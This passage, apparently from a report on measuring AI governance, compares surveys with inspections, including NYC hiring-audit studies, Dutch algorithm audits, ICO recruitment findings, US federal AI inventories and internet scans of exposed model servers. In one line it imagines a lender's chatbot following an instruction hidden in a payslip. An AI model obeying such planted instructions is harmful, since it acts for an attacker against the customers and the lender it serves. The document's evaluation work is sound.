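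A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, which is plausible for such short lists, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with three for a direct question to all 1,000 officers. The bank would need about 13,000 officers to bring the list experiment's margin down to three points. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment to study AI-assisted cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates, a population large enough for the method.

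List experiments usually produce more admissions than direct questions, but some of the extra admissions may be mistakes. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked the method against individual records, and in both it was less accurate than asking directly. In Uganda, 18% of the firms that reported tax evasion through the list had not evaded tax, compared with 5% of those that reported it when asked directly. The researchers blamed the complexity of the task, which might well confuse a busy manager on the telephone too.

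Asking about the last specific case is a better way to deal with misjudgement. A survey could ask workers what they did with the last AI answer they used at work, instead of how often they check AI output. The developers in METR's study gave usable times for individual tasks even though they misjudged the overall effect of AI, which is some reason to expect better answers to questions about specific cases.

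Asking workers only about the last answer would also make the results easier to interpret. In both of the invented workplaces described earlier, 66 of 100 workers had skipped a check at least once. With the new question, about five workers would report a skipped check in the workplace where everyone skips 5% of checks, and 66 would in the workplace where 66 workers never check anything. To estimate the share of all output that goes unchecked, researchers would also have to ask how often people use AI and give heavy users more weight.

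A survey could similarly ask an organisation when it last ran a security test, which system it tested, who carried out the test, whether the language model was in scope and what the testers found. A security chief can say "yes, we test" without thinking of a particular test, but if there had been none, she would have to invent many of the details to answer these questions. She may still choose to describe her best test rather than her latest.

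Asking two people in the same organisation can help reveal when one of them doesn't know the answer. SANS's results would be far more informative if it had paired each leader with a practitioner from the same company. If 50 of 100 leaders and 36 of their 100 practitioners report a programme, the pairs could disagree in as few as 14 companies or as many as 86, depending on which ones said yes. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed two people at each of 28 organisations for their 2020 study of machine-learning security, but they counted one answer per organisation. Even when two people agree, they can both be wrong. The lender's head of security and its chatbot developer may both believe that the supplier has tested the model because they read the same brochure.

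Survey companies can't demand documents as an inspector can, but they could ask a random sample of respondents to show some. Suppose 64 of 100 organisations say they have a process for assessing AI tools, and the documents suggest that 75% of those that said yes have one, as do 5% of those that said no. The true share is then about 50% (0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 5%). In this example, 32% of the organisations without a process said they had one, as did 96% of those with a process. Researchers could use these two rates to correct similar surveys. Some organisations would refuse to show anything, which might mean either that they have no process or that their lawyers won't let them share documents.

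## What inspectors find when they check the claims

Regulators, auditors and researchers sometimes check an organisation's documents or working practices instead of relying on its answers. The most informative published checks concern recruitment and government. They cover far fewer organisations than surveys do, but they show how an organisation's sincere answers can differ from what happens in practice.

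### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year an independent auditor must examine whether the tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of this "bias audit" on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit is a compulsory test of an AI system, though not a security test or a form of human review. Because the summary is public, outsiders can check for an audit much more easily than for a penetration test, whose results normally stay confidential.

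For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for these audits and notices in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then verified what the students had found and emailed employers in case the students had missed something. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with job openings in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

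This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a person. For example, an employer that scores applicants with software and interviews the 20 highest scorers needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score the same weight as the CV and the cover letter does not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers how they use a tool, and a student reading a careers page can't see how recruiters use the score.

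Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private to avoid legal trouble. It may send its notices to applicants by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. Or it may have posted the documents somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law and which are not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

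The share of covered employers that posted an audit is unknown because it is unclear how many of the 267 employers the law covers. If it covers all of them, the share is 5%. If it covers 50, the share is 28%, and if it covers only the 14 that posted an audit, it is 100%. Those 14 may also include employers that the law does not cover, since some may publish an audit just to be safe. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, its tool fell outside the law.

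An employer can therefore avoid a compulsory test by saying that its recruiters make the decision. It also has a financial reason to do so, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that shows large differences between groups could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs much more. *Null Compliance* does not show how many employers reason this way. But nobody outside the company normally checks its claim that recruiters give the score little weight.

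A longer search found more audits but did not solve this problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. According to an industry report they cite, over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. However, much of that software may fall outside the law.

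The law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool. Some employers and auditors also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so later inspectors could not confirm that the first audit had existed.

#### What a posted audit proves

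Having an audit report does not guarantee that the test was informative. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of data about real applicants, and in some of these the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may contain little or no information about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much it contained.

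Missing information about applicants can also change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, just high enough to pass a common rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 27% (40 of 150) and the ratio to 0.53. If the tool advanced those 50 women instead, the women's rate rises to 60%, higher than the men's 50%.

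In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues made the worst-case assumption about these applicants, 70% of the published ratios they could recalculate might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was 28%. The worst case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves many of the reassuring results in doubt. A survey on whether independent experts had tested employers' hiring tools would still count all of these employers as having had theirs tested, just as a survey on security testing would count a lender whose penetration test left out the language model.

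#### Two inspections of the same 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

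The 17 potential violations may not involve 17 different companies, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so DCI has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

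The difference between one and 17 shows how much an inspection's result depends on the inspector. The department did not use its investigations workbook for these reviews or consult the city's own technology office. An inspector who only confirms that an audit is posted online will pass a company whose auditor made up the applicants' scores. Both reviews also covered only companies that had published something, so employers that had posted nothing might have done better or worse.

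The department mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know that software scored them. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers comply, although the department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

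The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which might reveal how much weight recruiters give the score. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The Comptroller's staff thought the law allows the department to look for such violations, whereas Wright and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that it had no power to do so.

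Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and more technical staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has examined individual algorithms used by the government. In its first review, it found that people could analyse how the algorithms it examined worked, so they were not "black boxes". Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) also warned that the government can become dependent on outside suppliers, and must protect the data well enough to prevent sabotage, espionage and crime. The audit office then developed an assessment framework with government organisations because the government had no set of basic requirements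 for algorithms.

The Netherlands Court of Audit applied an audit framework to nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The nine included simple systems, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address, and others that partly automate decisions about people, for example on housing benefit.

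Six failures out of nine is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about government algorithms in general. Even if the auditors had chosen the nine at random, the failure rate across all such algorithms could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. An algorithm also counts as failing whether it misses one requirement or most of them. The lack of an earlier framework is almost as important as the failures, because an official asked in a 2020 survey whether her algorithm met basic requirements would have had no list to check it against and could only have answered from a general impression.

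An audit can cover IT security with only a security assessment. An auditor might ask who is allowed to change a system, whether former employees can still log in and how the organisation approves updates. The lender's chatbot could pass all these checks and still follow an instruction hidden in a payslip.

Failing an audit is also not always a reason to switch a system off. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit points out that without it, civil servants have more manual work and receive fewer warnings of possible misuse. Whether applicants are better off depends on how many errors staff make without the algorithm, which an audit of the algorithm alone does not measure.

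In 2024 the auditors covered far more systems in much less depth. Seventy government organisations said they were using or had used 433 AI systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, and NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) puts the number in use at 120 or more. Organisations that had assessed a system's risks usually considered them minimal, but the auditors noticed that some of these systems could still violate people's privacy, NL Times reports. The organisations listed the systems and rated the risks themselves, so these figures are closer to survey results than to findings from the inspection of nine algorithms two years earlier.

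Later inspections suggest that the problem persists. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (February 2026) described a dispute over the service that assesses whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, following findings by justice ministry inspectors. An experienced probation officer might overrule a score that looks wrong for a particular prisoner, but she would find it much harder to notice a small error that affects every score, because she has no correct scores to compare them with.

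### Human involvement in British recruitment

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined whether people review automated decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told it how they use automated tools in recruitment. The results are in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*.

Under UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Extra safeguards apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as rejecting a job application may. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person who can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who merely applies the system's result does not count. Neither does a psychologist who helped design the scoring, because she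 did that work long before any candidate applied.

Most of the employers believed they passed this test, saying they required hiring managers to look at the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

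The ICO also describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Suppose that its tool marks 1,500 of them green, 2,500 amber and 6,000 red. A hiring team spends five minutes on each green application and on half of the ambers, and two seconds on each red one. This takes about 229 hours for the greens and ambers and just over three hours for the reds. The team has considered only 2,750 applications, or 28%, but these include everyone who gets a job, so the company could truthfully say that a person reviews every candidate it hires. Giving every applicant five minutes would take 833 hours, and saving that time was probably a major reason for buying the tool.

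The ICO's findings also suggest that the amount of review can depend on what the system recommends. If the tool gives a good candidate a high score, a manager is likely to look at her file. If it wrongly gives her a low score, probably nobody will. Reviewers are then least likely to see the errors that most need review, and an average catch rate for the whole process would not show this.

These employers did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for candidates to contest a decision and ask for a person to review it. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, only a few regularly reviewed their results for bias. Some had not completed the assessment of risks to people's data that should come before such processing, and many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the legal minimum.

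The ICO's finding is better evidence than a survey answer, because the regulator compared what employers said about human involvement with how they used their tools. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, because the employers volunteered and the ICO does not say how many of them had it. The ICO calls the work "not an audit or investigation". It looked at processes and did not measure how many candidates the tools wrongly rejected. Employers that agree to speak to a regulator probably think they have little to hide, so the problem may well be at least as common among the rest. But volunteers may also use these tools more heavily than other employers, which would make them more likely to have the problem.

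*Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey about AI by Zinc, a company that sells background checks. Of the 1,000 British recruitment and human-resources professionals surveyed, 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. This figure leaves out managers like those in the ICO's case study, who would say that they had rejected the red candidates themselves.

The ICO had earlier audited several companies that make recruitment tools, in 2024, and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026). Many of these companies did not design or market their scores for making decisions, yet some employers were using them that way. Even if a supplier tests its product thoroughly, only an inspection of the employer would find a manager who glances at the scores and rejects every candidate marked red.

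### What US agencies declare about their riskiest systems

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. They must also apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, set out the safeguard requirement in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies compile the lists themselves and report any waivers that exempt a system from the safeguards.

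For 2025 the agencies listed 445 high-impact uses, of which 215 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, as GovExec (2026) reports. They include software that summarises patients' clinical data and a voice assistant for call centres. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorts what agencies declared about each safeguard into four groups:

| Safeguard for the 445 high-impact uses | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
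|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies report that they have established testing for 10% of their high-impact uses and a human failsafe for 8%. These percentages are based on counting blank entries as "no". Counting every blank as "yes" would raise them to 82% for testing and 80% for a human failsafe. If testing were as common among the blank entries as among the completed ones, it would be in place for 35% of uses. The inventory can't show which of these estimates is most accurate.

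Almost exactly the same number of answers is missing for every safeguard, which suggests that agencies left the whole set of questions blank for about 317 uses. Veterans Affairs has only 215 high-impact uses, so it can't account for all of these. Some of the systems may not have been in operation yet, and an agency has good reason not to have tested a system it is still building. FedScoop reports that most uses in the full inventory, which includes uses that are not high-impact, were still in pilots or earlier stages.

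Even the 45 established cases may not involve security testing. A hospital that compares AI summaries with patients' records before launch has tested the system, but may never have tried to attack it. "Human failsafe" is similarly broad, and could mean that a nurse reads every summary or that somebody can switch the software off.

The list of high-impact uses also depends on the agencies' own judgement. FedScoop reports that OMB told them to consider the possible effects of an AI system's output whether or not a person oversees the decision. This avoids a gap in New York City's law, which lets an employer leave a tool out by saying that people make the decision. But agencies still differed in how thoroughly they classified their systems and how fully they followed the required practices. An agency that classifies few systems as high-impact has fewer safeguards to report, and could look better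 than a more careful one.

The New York State Comptroller checked how New York City's agencies track their AI tools in a follow-up to a 2023 audit. As of April 2026, the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report what they used, and left some risk assessments voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies were reporting better, using more AI, or both. Like the unapproved AI tools that companies fail to track, systems missing from an inventory are probably less likely than others to have been tested.

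### Internet scans and contractors' scores

Researchers can make some checks without the organisation's cooperation. In an internet scan, a researcher's computer tries to connect to a very large number of internet addresses and records which ones respond. Software that runs language models often responds in a recognisable way and may list the models it holds. An agent tool server, which gives an AI agent access to tools such as a company's files, calendar or customer database, may also respond in a recognisable way. If such a server responds without requiring a password, the researcher can count it as openly reachable.

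Suppose a developer at the lender copies the chatbot and its tool server to a rented computer for a weekend experiment, and forgets to switch them off or set a password. A scan could find the server and show that it offers a tool called "look up customer". This is direct evidence of a weakness that a survey would almost certainly miss, because a survey depends on someone at the lender knowing about the server and being willing to admit to it.

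The scan would not show whether the lender tests its AI. The lender may have hired good testers who did not know about the forgotten copy, or the developer may have set it up after the testers left. The testers may also have found the open server and reported it to a manager who did nothing, as often happens with serious findings from penetration tests. A server that does not answer could be well protected and tested, or it could sit behind a company firewall that nobody has tried to get past. This kind of count would also miss most of a deployer's AI, including a chatbot that customers reach through an ordinary website.

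It is also hard to tell how many organisations run the servers that a scan finds. For example, a scan might find 10,000 open model servers, of which 6,000 belong to hobbyists and students and 1,000 are decoys that security researchers have set up to attract attackers. The other 3,000 might belong to 800 organisations, because some have several. A server's address often identifies only the company that rents out the computer, so the researcher may not be able to work out any of these figures except the total. If she adds up scans from several months, she may also count one server many times as its address changes.

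A researcher who finds a server by scanning can't safely learn more by using it. She can read its list of tools, but opening a customer's account to see whether a tool works would be an intrusion, and probably a crime. Scans can therefore find particular mistakes and track whether they become more common, but they can't measure the share of deployers that do security testing, because they don't show how many deployers there are or what any of them has tested.

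US defence contracting offers a better model for checking self-reports, although it concerns ordinary IT rather than AI. Contractors that handle certain sensitive government information score themselves against 110 security requirements. They start with 110 points and subtract one, three or five for each requirement they do not meet. Government assessors can then score the same contractor with the same method.

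If a contractor gives itself 105 points and the assessors give it 70, the two assessments can be compared to find the requirements on which they disagree. The contractor may have misunderstood a requirement, for example by thinking that only some employees needed a second proof of identity when the assessors expected it for everyone. If it claimed to keep records of logins and had none, that is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. The comparison still needs care, because the contractor's security may have changed between the two dates, and the government may choose to visit contractors that it already suspects.

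A contractor may exaggerate to win work, but it risks a fraud case if it knowingly submits a false score. Few organisations face a similar risk for their answers to surveys about AI, and the survey questions are much vaguer than a list of 110 requirements.

### A survey that inspects some of its respondents

Inspections cost much more than questionnaires, so researchers could ask a large random sample of AI deployers about security testing, then inspect only a random selection of those that said yes and of those that said no. Suppose 600 of 1,000 organisations say they tested the security of their AI in the past year. Inspectors visit 100 of these and find records of a test at 55. They also visit 50 of the 400 that said no and find records at two.

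The estimated share that tests is then:

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.346, or about 35%

The second term adds the organisations that had tested but answered no. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 28% and 41%. The questionnaire alone would have given an estimate of 60% with a margin of three points. That range, from 57% to 63%, is narrower, but all of it is far too high.

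Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of inspections. Another 1,000 questionnaires would barely reduce the margin of error, while doubling the inspections to 300 would bring it below five points. Without the questionnaire, inspecting 150 organisations at random would have given a margin of almost eight points, and matching the combined design would have taken about 210 inspections. The questionnaire therefore saves about 60 inspections, which is worthwhile if 1,000 questionnaires cost less than those 60 inspections would.

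In this example, about 95% of the organisations that had tested said they had, and about 41% of those that hadn't tested also claimed they had. Researchers could use these rates to correct the results of a later survey that uses the same question with similar organisations, though the rates would go out of date if, say, insurers started to demand proof of testing.

#### What counts as a record

The result depends on what the inspectors accept as evidence of a test. Before the first visit, the researchers would have to decide whether a test must have a dated report, whether the report must name the AI system, and whether the test must have covered the language model. The inspectors should not know an organisation's questionnaire answers, since they might search harder for a missing report if they expected to find one. Two inspectors could also assess some organisations separately. If they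 disagreed as much as the two public bodies did over the 32 companies in New York, the margin of six points would be far too small.

Inspectors who rely on records can undercount or overcount security testing. If a security team spends a useful afternoon attacking the chatbot but never writes it down, the inspectors would wrongly count the organisation among those that do not test. Another organisation might have a polished report from a tester who barely examined the system. If the inspectors recorded the scope, the number of days and what the testers found, readers could apply a stricter definition of testing than the researchers did.

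To check human review, the inspectors would need more than documents, because a policy requiring officers to read every file is not evidence that they do. At the lender, they could pick 200 refusals at random and check the computer's logs to see whether the officer opened the payslip before clicking, and for how long. The logs would not show whether she thought about it. But if the officer never opened the payslip in 150 of the 200 cases, the inspectors would know that most refusals had no real review, which they could not learn from an override rate. They should sample approvals separately, given the ICO's evidence that managers look at good and bad scores differently.

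#### Cost, access and refusal

If each inspection takes a specialist two days, including preparation and writing up, and a day costs £1,000, 150 inspections cost £300,000. Remote checks would be cheaper. An organisation could share its screen for an hour and show the first pages of its latest test report, or ask the testing company to confirm the date and scope. Inspectors would miss what they might learn from talking to staff, but they could check several times as many organisations for the same money. A sensible compromise would be to visit some of the organisations already checked remotely, to see how often the remote checks were wrong.

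Access is a bigger difficulty. A test report may describe weaknesses the organisation has not fixed, so its lawyers won't want outsiders to take a copy. Logs of credit decisions contain customers' personal data. Researchers could agree to read documents on the organisation's premises, take away only a few yes-or-no answers and publish no names. They would also need to settle beforehand what happens if they find something dangerous, such as a flaw that gives access to customers' accounts. They could hardly ignore it, but organisations would be less willing to take part if they expected the researchers to tell the regulator.

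Many would still refuse, and refusals can add more error to the estimate than the small sample does. Suppose the researchers approached 150 of the organisations that said yes, and 50 refused, leaving 100 to inspect. If all 50 had tested, the confirmed share among those that said yes would be 105 out of 150, or 70%. If none had, it would be 55 out of 150, or 37%. The overall estimate could then be anywhere from 24% to 44%, before allowing for sampling error. Organisations without records have the most obvious reason to refuse, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

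Researchers could reduce refusals by asking for consent to a possible inspection before the questionnaire begins. Some organisations would drop out at that point, and those that stayed would probably answer more accurately because they might have to prove what they say. But the researchers could no longer use the answers to work out how much organisations exaggerate in an ordinary survey. To measure that, they could warn only a randomly chosen half of the sample. If 60% of the unwarned organisations said they tested and only 45% of the warned ones did, the warning would have removed a good part of the exaggeration at almost no cost.

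A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, which avoids most refusals. Staff may be less candid, though, because those who fear a fine will prepare for the visit and answer only what they are asked. To reduce that fear, the regulator could offer not to penalise anyone for what it finds in a randomly selected inspection, unless customers are in immediate danger. A national statistics office might do even better, if the law lets it require answers but bars it from sharing them with enforcement bodies.
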